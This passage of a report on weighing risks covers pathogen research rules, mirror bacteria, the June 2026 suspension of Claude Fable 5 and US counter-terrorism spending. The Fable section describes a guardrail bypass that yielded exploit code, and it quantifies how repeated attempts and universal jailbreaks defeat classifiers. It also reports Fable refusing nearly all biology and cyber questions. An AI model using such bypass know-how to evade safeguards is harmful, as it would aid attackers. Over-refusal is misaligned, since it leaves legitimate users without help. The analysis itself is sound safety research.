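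That extra benefit could be large. If natural pandemics kill 17 million people every 50 years, or 340,000 a year on average, research that cut the toll by 1% would save 3,400 lives a year, twice the expected loss from one laboratory at the low end of the range. CDC scientists say they used findings from the ferret studies when deciding where to send teams in Cambodia. Lipsitch and Inglesby answer that nobody has shown that the findings improved these decisions, since nobody has ever identified a pandemic strain before its pandemic began. Defenders of the research can fairly say that only an experiment could prove that H5N1 can spread between mammals, but governments had reason to prepare for an H5N1 pandemic before the experiments, and some were already stockpiling vaccines.

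A funder can also refuse to pay for the work. This removes the risk from an experiment only if nobody else carries it out. The editorial *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2016) warned that a long pause could leave important work undone or move it elsewhere. If the work moved to a less careful laboratory, the total risk could rise.

### American policy from 2012 to 2026

The first pause was voluntary. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025) recounts that in January 2012, Fouchier and 38 other researchers agreed to a 60-day pause on work to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They resumed about a year later.

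In October 2014, after the accidents at the CDC, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. "Gain of function" means giving an organism a new or stronger property, and most such research is harmless. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review for proposals to enhance potential pandemic pathogens. A broader review policy followed in 2024.

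On 5 May 2025, President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy. The government completed that policy, *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), in July 2026. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes it as the first explicit prohibition on such research.

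The policy covers any biological agent, not only those on a list. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new hosts, and reviving an extinct pathogen. An independent body must first review any experiment that only might produce such an outcome. A researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

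These rules leave much to judgement. According to a footnote, people should weigh an experiment's value for medicines and vaccines against its possible harm, so even the ban includes some balancing of risks and benefits. An outcome also doesn't trigger review if experts consider it "technically possible, but highly unlikely". That saves reviewers from examining every experiment, but a very unlikely outcome can still have a large expected loss. If an experiment had a one in 1,000 chance of creating a virus like the one in Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation, the expected loss would be between about two and 1,900 deaths per laboratory-year.

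Lipsitch has long wanted stricter rules, but he thinks the new US rules could prove either too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall says the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The same article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so stopping research on it probably does much less to prevent a pandemic than stopping work on enhanced influenza.

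Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November. Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance to universities, which have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review system are in place. The funding ban does not cover privately funded experiments, and stopping those would require a new law, according to the policy.

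### Mirror bacteria

Many scientists have concluded that no level of containment is good enough for mirror bacteria. Many molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things mostly use only one of them. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes mirror biology as still in its infancy.

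In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), the biologist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues argued that nobody should create mirror cells, which some of them had hoped to do. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. It could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with little to stop it.

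A level 4 laboratory makes an escape less likely, but each year of work would carry some risk of error, theft or deliberate release. Scientists could try to design a bacterium that cannot survive outside the laboratory, but evolution might undo the safeguard, or somebody could make a version without it. An influenza outbreak eventually slows as people become immune. Adamala and her colleagues feared that a mirror bacterium might instead persist indefinitely, leaving no chance to recover and improve the safeguards.

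One objection is that a mirror bacterium would starve, because most nutrients in nature have the wrong form for it. The 2024 paper argued that some nutrients are identical to their mirror images and that engineers could enable the organism to use others. This is plausible, but nobody has tested how well a whole mirror organism would survive, and a realistic test would require making the organism that the scientists want to avoid creating. The estimate of harm therefore rests on argument, as it did for the collider. Here the argument supports stopping, so a mistake in it would lead to some lost research rather than a catastrophe.

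Those losses also seem modest. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, explains that mirror molecules could lead to better medicines, but chemists can make them without creating a living organism. It is hard to decide where to stop, since research on larger mirror molecules may also bring a mirror cell closer. Some scientists therefore worry that an early ban would obstruct useful chemistry, while waiting until a mirror cell is nearly feasible would leave less time to agree on a ban.

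*How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that by June 2026 scientists were campaigning to ban or heavily restrict research that could lead to mirror organisms. The following month, a US policy barred federal funding for creating them, among other work. 虎嗅网 reports that no government has yet outlawed the research. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that scientists may have a way to detect mirror life. Detection could give earlier warning of an escape, but people would still need a way to stop the organism from spreading.

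## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Scientists can still decide never to make mirror bacteria, but AI companies already sell models that could help people attack computer networks or develop biological weapons. The companies rely on guardrails to prevent such uses. In June 2026 an order from the US government led Anthropic to shut down its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release, because researchers had found a way past Fable's guardrails. Fable returned on 1 July with a stricter filter, though some risk of another bypass remained.

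### From the launch to the return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that it trusted to use the model for defending software. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. If a classifier detected a risky request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

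Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking those guardrails. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of prohibited requests. However, Anthropic had reported at launch that AISI made progress towards one in a short test.

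Researchers at Amazon then found a bypass. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it let them use Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and warned that the models could be jailbroken, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

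The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export controls, as Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported. The order took effect at once and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

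On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day with a new classifier aimed at the bypass.

### The dispute over one bypass

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes a post in which David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, set out the government's case. Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so Sacks thought it could hardly dismiss a bypass that let the public use one. Officials said in Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies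 had found a workaround that gave Fable users all of Mythos's hacking abilities.

Anthropic's side denied refusing to fix anything. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that it suspected "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider" and that it expected somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aimed to make such jailbreaks very hard to produce, and to detect and stop any successful attack quickly. It described Amazon's finding as narrow and argued that no developer could release a new model if such findings justified a recall. Anthropic later reported that at least eight other models, including some from other companies, could write the same exploit code.

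Many security specialists agreed, and Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. More than 40 people had signed it by the evening of 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that the order took the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", since attackers could do the same things with other models, including Chinese ones. Stamos added that only the Mythos models could turn findings like Amazon's into complete automated attacks.

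The evidence suggests that this bypass was not very dangerous. Anthropic was judging its own product, and many of the signatories presumably wanted to keep using it, but outsiders with the Amazon report could easily check whether ordinary models produce the same results. The government also lifted its controls after Anthropic blocked one technique, which would have been strange if officials still believed that Fable's users could reach all of Mythos's abilities.

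The government had a better argument, which was that a minor bypass within days of launch suggests that people will find others, some of them more harmful. American nuclear regulators similarly treat near misses as evidence of how likely a meltdown is. But export controls were an odd remedy, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American as for a foreigner. They make more sense against foreign access, and Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the White House was also worried about Chinese use of Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this concern when they discussed the jailbreak.

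### The safety margin

A typical classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and the company blocks requests that score above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, and it made this margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass only got Fable to answer requests within this margin, which were for routine defensive work that the classifiers would normally have blocked as a precaution.

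Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful:

| Threshold | Share of harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Share of legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 100 | 1% | 9,990 |
| Cautious | 98% | 20 | 5% | 49,950 |

The cautious threshold stops 80 more harmful requests a day and blocks about 40,000 more legitimate ones, or 500 for each additional harmful request stopped. This is worthwhile if the average harmful request would do more than 500 times as much damage as a false alarm. That is easy to believe for help with a biological weapon, but less obvious for a question about a well-known software flaw. Harmful requests are so rare that they make up only 2% of what the cautious filter blocks.

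Outside testers soon saw the drawbacks of Fable's safety margin. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable handed about 8% of the testing company Artificial Analysis's benchmark tasks to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, found that Fable refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. The classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

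A classifier that better distinguishes harmful from harmless requests can reduce false alarms without letting more harm through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an attempt to build one. Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions at launch, because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained it. In tests of the August update, the number of biology requests blocked and passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

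The update mostly helps people with questions about health or schoolwork. Fable still passes on requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists gain much less. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally" block dangerous requests, but without the rates of missed requests before and after the update, outsiders cannot tell whether it reduced safety.

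### Many attempts against a 99% filter

A filter that blocks 99% of attempts offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, a 1% chance of success on each adds up just as a 1% yearly risk does. The chance of at least one success reaches 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300, which a computer can make in an afternoon.

Detection greatly reduces an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of attempts, and each blocked attempt has a 10% chance of getting the attacker's account banned. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 9.9% chance (10% of 99%) of leading to a ban. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned is therefore 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099), or about 9%.

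| Chance that a blocked attempt leads to a ban | Chance of success with one account | With ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100%, eventually | 100%, eventually |
| 1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 9% | 62% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% |

Bans achieve little if attackers can easily open new accounts, so checks on customers' identity and payments can matter as much as a better filter. Anthropic also keeps records of Fable's use for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, although it says this policy does real harm to its relations with customers.

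A serious attacker may also need help with several tasks. If the attacker needs three prohibited answers and has to get each past the filter separately, the 9% chance for one account falls to about one in 1,300. A universal jailbreak removes this protection by unlocking all three answers together, which makes it a common-cause failure. Anthropic therefore has good reason to worry much more about universal jailbreaks than narrow ones.

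Real attempts are not independent. A filter may block the same request every time, so repeating it would be useless, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better with every attempt. Anthropic's 99% figure also applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, so it provides little evidence of how well Fable resists techniques that nobody has reported. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

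### Grading jailbreaks by severity

In June the company and the government had no common standard for how serious a jailbreak was. After Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it was developing with partners such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on the sum of four scores:

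- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but cannot lower it.

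Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but one that lets a model find it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense when deciding whether to withdraw one model, but it works less well as a rule for the whole industry. Each company could use its competitors' models as the baseline. If all of them then released slightly more dangerous models, every new jailbreak could score low while attackers gained more and more help.

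Anthropic said Amazon's finding gave attackers nothing new, so it would presumably score CJS-0. Officials disputed that claim, so the scale would not have settled the argument in June. The scale would be more useful in such a dispute if someone other than the developer assigned the scores.

### Whether safeguards are improving

AISI's testers have found jailbreaks harder to produce over time. In December 2025 UKTN (2025) reported that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives the example of models for which the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. In May 2026, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026),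 Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

If an expert's time costs 200 dollars an hour, a jailbreak that takes seven hours to find costs 1,400 dollars, compared with about 33 dollars for one that takes ten minutes. Most attackers are less skilled than AISI's testers and would take longer, but an organised criminal group could easily afford several times that.

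Progress on safeguards depends on what developers choose to protect. Davies reports that breaking safeguards against biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, so he credits the gains to engineering work. More capable models may not be safer unless companies keep funding that work.

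Safeguards also differ widely between companies. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under 300 dollars each. An attacker can choose the least protected model that can do the job, so better safeguards on Fable reduce the overall risk only for tasks that less protected models cannot do. Davies found that models anyone can download are 15 times easier to compromise, and their developers cannot ban a user who runs a private copy.

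Developers' own tests also show improvement. Anthropic reported at launch that outsiders competing for rewards had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and at the end of June it still knew of none. But a company's failure to find a weakness is limited evidence that none exists. In tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, UK AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in the companies' biological safeguards, including new ways to create universal jailbreaks.

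Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a safety index in December that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A test that counted only refusals would give the best score to a model that refuses everything. The index includes common jailbreaking techniques, so it should help show whether companies are building better classifiers or just choosing more cautious thresholds.

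### Who accepts the remaining risk

Anthropic judged Fable's remaining risk acceptable on 9 June. The government disagreed three days later, then changed its mind before the end of the month. Neither specified what level of risk would be acceptable. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, but argues that the June order did not follow such a process.

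AI companies mostly make these decisions themselves and publish their evidence in system cards, which describe tests of a particular model, and in broader risk reports. Anthropic used both to discuss Fable's safeguards. These documents give outsiders something to check, but the company that writes them also profits from the release.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recommends borrowing more from older industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. Engineers first try to eliminate each hazard, then reduce the risk from those they cannot eliminate, and document the residual risk. A "risk owner" must then decide whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it.

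The developer of an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon could start by removing dangerous information from the training data. It cannot remove everything, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests. That training is also imperfect, so the developer adds further guardrails. The risk owner then has to accept the remaining risk or delay the release.

Feakins and colleagues criticise existing safety cases for AI because most concentrate on tests of the finished model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that tests are only part of the evidence. Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on Fable's cyber safeguards in the month before launch. This shows that it took the problem seriously, but a safety case of the kind Feakins and colleagues recommend would have influenced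 the model's development much earlier.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases, which he thinks make people reason worse. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers collect evidence for a proper safety case throughout development, and that his criticism applies to "paper safety", documents that merely approve what a company has already decided. Still, anyone who has to argue that a product is safe has a reason to look for favourable evidence. Some AI researchers want reviewers to read an opposing "risk case" as well, much as Ord and colleagues wanted a red team for collider experiments. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases. Those rejections are weak evidence about AI, because experts understand its hazards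 much less well.

They also recommend the British rule that a risk owner may stop only when further safeguards would cost grossly more than they are worth. They suggest that this helps with existential catastrophe, whose severity seems infinite. But if the harm were infinite, no safeguard that reduced its probability at all could cost more than it was worth. The rule works only if somebody puts a finite value on the harm, and it matters who does, because a company that accepts the risk of a pandemic accepts it on behalf of billions of people who never agreed to it.

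The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes an explicit test of residual risk. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reduce the risk from each hazard, and the overall risk, to a level they judge acceptable, without setting a numerical limit. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for most such systems.

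General-purpose models like Fable come under separate rules. Developers of the most powerful ones have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine them a year later, a month after Fable's return. Developers of models that were already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

A code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they are complying. Signatories, including Anthropic, must define in advance what level of risk they would accept, with a safety margin for errors in their estimates. If the risk turns out to be unacceptable, they must reduce it before going ahead, which may mean restricting or withdrawing the model. The developer still chooses the limit, whereas American nuclear regulators decide for themselves what counts as adequate protection. But the developer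 has to commit to that limit before a dispute begins, and European officials can ask the developer to justify it.

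## United States counter-terrorism spending after 2001

In the dispute over Fable 5, neither Anthropic nor the government said how much risk would be acceptable. American officials had left the same question open after 11 September 2001, when hijackers crashed four airliners and killed almost 3,000 people. For the next decade they added security measures because another attack was still possible, but that is true at any level of spending and so can justify any budget.

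### A trillion dollars in ten years

In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and Mark Stewart, an engineer who studies risk, estimate that the increase in domestic security cost the United States more than a trillion dollars in the decade after 2001. About $690 billion was direct spending by governments and companies. The other $417 billion was indirect costs, including $100 billion for the time passengers lost to airport screening. The total leaves out the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

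The Department of Homeland Security rarely estimated what this money achieved. Mueller and Stewart searched its reports and found only one published figure for how much a measure reduced risk. To decide which targets to protect, the department often scored vulnerability and consequences together out of 80, then added a score out of 20 for the likelihood of an attack. A dam that nobody would ever attack could therefore score 80, while a station that terrorists were certain to attack could score 70, with 50 for vulnerability and consequences and 20 for likelihood. Multiplying probability by loss would instead give the dam a risk of zero.

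Congress's auditors asked the Department of Homeland Security to compare the costs and benefits of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States. The department replied that a study "would place significant burdens on agency resources", although a few analysts could have done one within a year.

### The break-even calculation

Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the extra spending. Break-even analysis finds how many there would have to be for the spending to pay for itself, and people can then judge whether that number is believable. The yearly benefit of a measure is the number of attacks that would otherwise succeed, multiplied by the loss from each and by the share of that loss the measure prevents. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives

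break-even attacks per year = annual cost / (loss per attack × share prevented)

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, apply this to an increase of $75 billion a year in government spending. They assume that older measures and a more alert public prevent 45% of losses, and that the new spending prevents another 50%. The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 killed three people and cost about $500 million, mostly because it disrupted the city for days. For attacks of that size, the result is

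$75 billion / ($500 million × 0.5) = 300 attacks a year

The new spending would have to avert half of these, or 150.

| Type of attack | Loss | Attacks needed without security | Attacks the new spending must avert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 a year | 750 a year |
| Boston bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 150 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 15 a year |
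| September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 3 every 8 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 1 in 33 years | 1 in 67 years |

(The 2011 paper assumes that the spending prevents 45% of losses, and describes 1,667 attacks of $100 million each as the number it must stop. That is the number that would have to occur. Stopping 750 of them would be enough.)

In the twelve years after September 2001, 54 cases came to light in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States. The attacks killed 19 people. If all 54 cases had done as much damage as the Boston bombing, and the new spending had prevented every one, the benefit would have been about $2.25 billion a year, or three cents for each dollar spent. Even if the benefit were ten times larger, it would still be less than the spending.

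Counter-terrorism spending can fail a cost-benefit test as a whole even if some parts of it pass. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counter-terrorism. Assuming this prevented 90% of the losses from terrorism, it would pay for itself if an attack like that of September 2001 would otherwise happen once every 60 years. Mueller and Stewart accept that some people will find this plausible. Formal models of optimal spending estimate the value of the next dollar instead of the whole budget.

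### Cockpit doors and air marshals

After the 2001 attacks, regulators made airlines fit cockpit doors that resist intruders and small-arms fire. The government also expanded the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on some flights. In *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, Stewart and Mueller (2008) compare how well the two measures prevent hijackers from crashing an airliner into a target. Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008) quotes their estimates of cost and risk reduction.

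| Measure | Annual cost | Reduction in risk | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened cockpit doors | $40 million | 16.67% | $800,000 |
| Air marshals | $900 million | 1.67% | $180 million |

On these figures, such attacks would otherwise kill an average of 300 people a year, equivalent to a repeat of September 2001 every decade. The doors save 50 of those lives a year and the marshals save five. Stewart and Mueller consider $1 million to $10 million a reasonable price for saving a life. The marshals cost 18 times the top of that range per life saved, so they would fail the British gross disproportion test even if it allowed costs of ten times the benefits.

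The risk reductions, one sixth and one sixtieth, are estimates based on judgement. Even so, the marshals would have to prevent 30% of the risk to bring the cost down to $10 million per life saved, which is hard to believe because they are absent from most flights.

*Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) also counts economic damage. Stewart and Mueller find that the marshals, who by then cost $1.2 billion a year, are worth the money only if more than two such attacks would otherwise succeed every year. A secondary barrier, a light gate that the crew closes before opening the cockpit door in flight, is worth its cost if there would otherwise be one attack in 200 years. They suggest cutting the marshals' budget by 75%, installing barriers on every American airliner and doubling a programme that arms pilots. This would save about $865 million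 a year.

These comparisons cover only one kind of attack, and a strong cockpit door also protects an attacker who is already inside. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the airliner, killing all 150 people on board. A full analysis would weigh such deaths against the doors' benefits.

### Rare attacks with enormous losses

A record of small attacks may be a poor guide to the average loss, because one nuclear or biological attack could do more damage than all the others combined. Suppose that without the new spending there would be ten attacks a year like the Boston bombing and one like September 2001 every 20 years. The expected loss would be $15 billion a year, and preventing half of it would be worth $7.5 billion, or ten cents per dollar spent.

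The calculation can also include a small chance of a far worse attack, such as the $5 trillion nuclear explosion or a biological attack that kills 17 million people worldwide. That death toll is the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for an escaped influenza virus. At $9 million per death, the value American nuclear regulators used, the loss would be $153 trillion.

| Added risk | Expected loss per year | Benefit per dollar, if spending prevents half |
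|---|---|---|
| None | $15 billion | 10 cents |
| Nuclear explosion, 1 in 100 a year | $65 billion | 43 cents |
| Nuclear explosion, 1 in 30 a year | $182 billion | $1.21 |
| Pandemic, 1 in 10,000 a year | $30 billion | 20 cents |
| Pandemic, 1 in 1,000 a year | $168 billion | $1.12 |

A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a pandemic is enough to reverse the result, and experience cannot rule it out, because at that rate the chance of getting through 25 years without one is 97.5%. Mueller and Stewart recall that a leading terrorism scholar predicted in 1996 that some groups would "almost certainly" use weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future, and that this had not happened by 2011. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but it is weak evidence against a yearly risk of one in 1,000.

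The table is weak because it assumes that the spending prevents half of every kind of loss. Guards at public buildings and airport checkpoints do almost nothing to stop a virus. If the $75 billion prevented only 1% of the pandemic risk, the benefit would fall from $1.12 to 12 cents per dollar. Yet a separate programme that cost $1 billion a year and cut the same risk by 1% would be worth $1.5 billion. Mueller and Stewart similarly argue that people who consider nuclear terrorism dangerously likely should pay for measures against it, not for general protection. They are right that the size of a possible loss supports a measure only to the extent that the measure reduces that loss. Some general spending, such as intelligence work, may reduce both kinds of risk, but their totals do not separate this spending from the rest.

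### Deterrence and fear

Defenders of the spending also say that the 54 known cases are too few because security deters people who never begin a plot. Deterred attacks belong in the calculation, but nobody can count them. Mueller and Stewart reply that a determined terrorist can easily find an unguarded target, and that there were few plots in the months after September 2001, before most of the new measures were working. These points are good evidence against the value of guarding particular places, but weaker evidence against police and intelligence work, which can discourage attacks anywhere. Pushing terrorists towards other targets can also save lives, since a bomb in a shopping centre usually kills fewer people than an airliner crashing into a skyscraper.

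Fear of terrorism also does damage. Lost economic output accounts for $70 billion to $140 billion of the estimated $200 billion cost of the September 2001 attacks. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that, by the end of 2003, 2,300 more people had died on American roads because fear of flying and the inconvenience of screening led travellers to drive. A measure that reassures people could therefore be useful even if it never stops a terrorist.

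A study for the Department of Homeland Security recommended valuing a death from terrorism at twice the usual amount. This would raise the cost of an attack like that of September 2001 only from $200 billion to $220 billion, so it barely changes the break-even point. Security measures can also do harm. One study attributes about 500 extra road deaths a year to airport delays and costs that make people drive instead of fly. By comparison, Muslim extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide, outside war zones, in the years after 2001.

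Telling people the odds would be a cheaper way to try to reduce fear, but it may not work. An American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack is about one in 3.5 million a year. Gregory Treverton, a risk analyst at the RAND Corporation, used to tell audiences that their risk was essentially zero, but found that this hardly satisfied them. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2009) offers a reason: people may overestimate a danger and take excessive precautions when examples come easily to mind.

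### Why measures accumulate

Herley explains why security measures are easier to add than to remove. A successful attack can show that the existing measures are not enough, but no observation can show that one of them is unnecessary. For example, to refute an official's claim that air marshals are necessary for security, somebody would have to show that an airline is secure without them, and no number of years without an attack would prove that.

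The weaker claim that a measure improves security is almost as hard to refute. If people with and without the measure suffer equally few attacks, its supporters can say that it is a backup, like lifeboats, which help only if the ship sinks. They can also say that attackers have not yet noticed the vulnerability of people without it, or that attacks are too rare for a difference to show. If an attack affects one computer user in a million each year, a fair comparison may require watching millions of users for several years.

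These replies are sometimes correct, so Herley does not conclude that such measures are useless. But accepting all of them leads to absurd demands. For example, experts tell people to use a different random password for every account, which for 100 accounts would mean memorising as much information as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

Break-even analysis partly avoids this problem, because nobody has to prove that a measure has no effect. Critics of the air marshals can accept that the marshals reduce risk and still object to their cost.

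Politicians have their own reasons to keep adding measures. Mueller and Stewart cite the journalist James Fallows's observation that nobody can prove a supporter of more security wrong. The supporter can say that the measures worked if there is no attack, and that the country needs more of them if there is one. A politician who cuts a measure will take the blame for any later attack. Governments occasionally drop one anyway. In July 2025 the United States stopped requiring most airline passengers to take off their shoes at checkpoints, a rule that followed a failed shoe bombing in 2001. Officials credited better technology and other layers of security, and did not say that the rule had been unnecessary.

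The wish to eliminate a risk completely may also distort spending. Zero-risk bias is a preference for eliminating a small risk over a larger reduction in a big one. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, tested for it with a questionnaire that they posted to legislators, judges, company executives, economists, environmentalists and experts on waste. In one question, a landfill causes eight cancers a year in a city of two million people, and another causes four a year in a city of one million. The respondents ranked three plans:

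| Plan | Cancers left in larger city | Cancers left in smaller city | Cancers prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up part of both sites | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Clean up the smaller city's site completely | 6 (version 1) or 7 (version 2) | 0 | 6 or 5 |
| Concentrate on the larger city | 3 | 3 | 6 |

In version 1, all three plans prevented six cancers, so the 18% of respondents who ranked the complete cleanup first were not making a mistake. In version 2, the complete cleanup prevented the fewest cancers, but 42% of respondents did not rank it last and 11% ranked it first. The 11% is the clearer evidence of bias, because people who misread the question or answered carelessly would also often fail to rank it last.

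Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed the bias most often, and economists and waste experts least. This is worrying if legislators set security budgets the same way, but only about 9% of the legislators surveyed returned the questionnaire. Later experiments found the bias more often in abstract tasks than in concrete ones, so it may affect real budgets less than the survey suggests.

### Evidence for cutting a measure

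Herley recommends stating in advance the conditions under which a security measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions arise and there is no difference, the claim that the measure works was wrong. Real attacks are usually too rare to provide such a test, but trials can. For example, some airlines relied on flight attendants to block the way to the cockpit while its door was open. Stewart and Mueller describe trials with highly trained attackers in which blocking by the crew alone did "not produce satisfactory results", which is a reason to replace the practice with a barrier.

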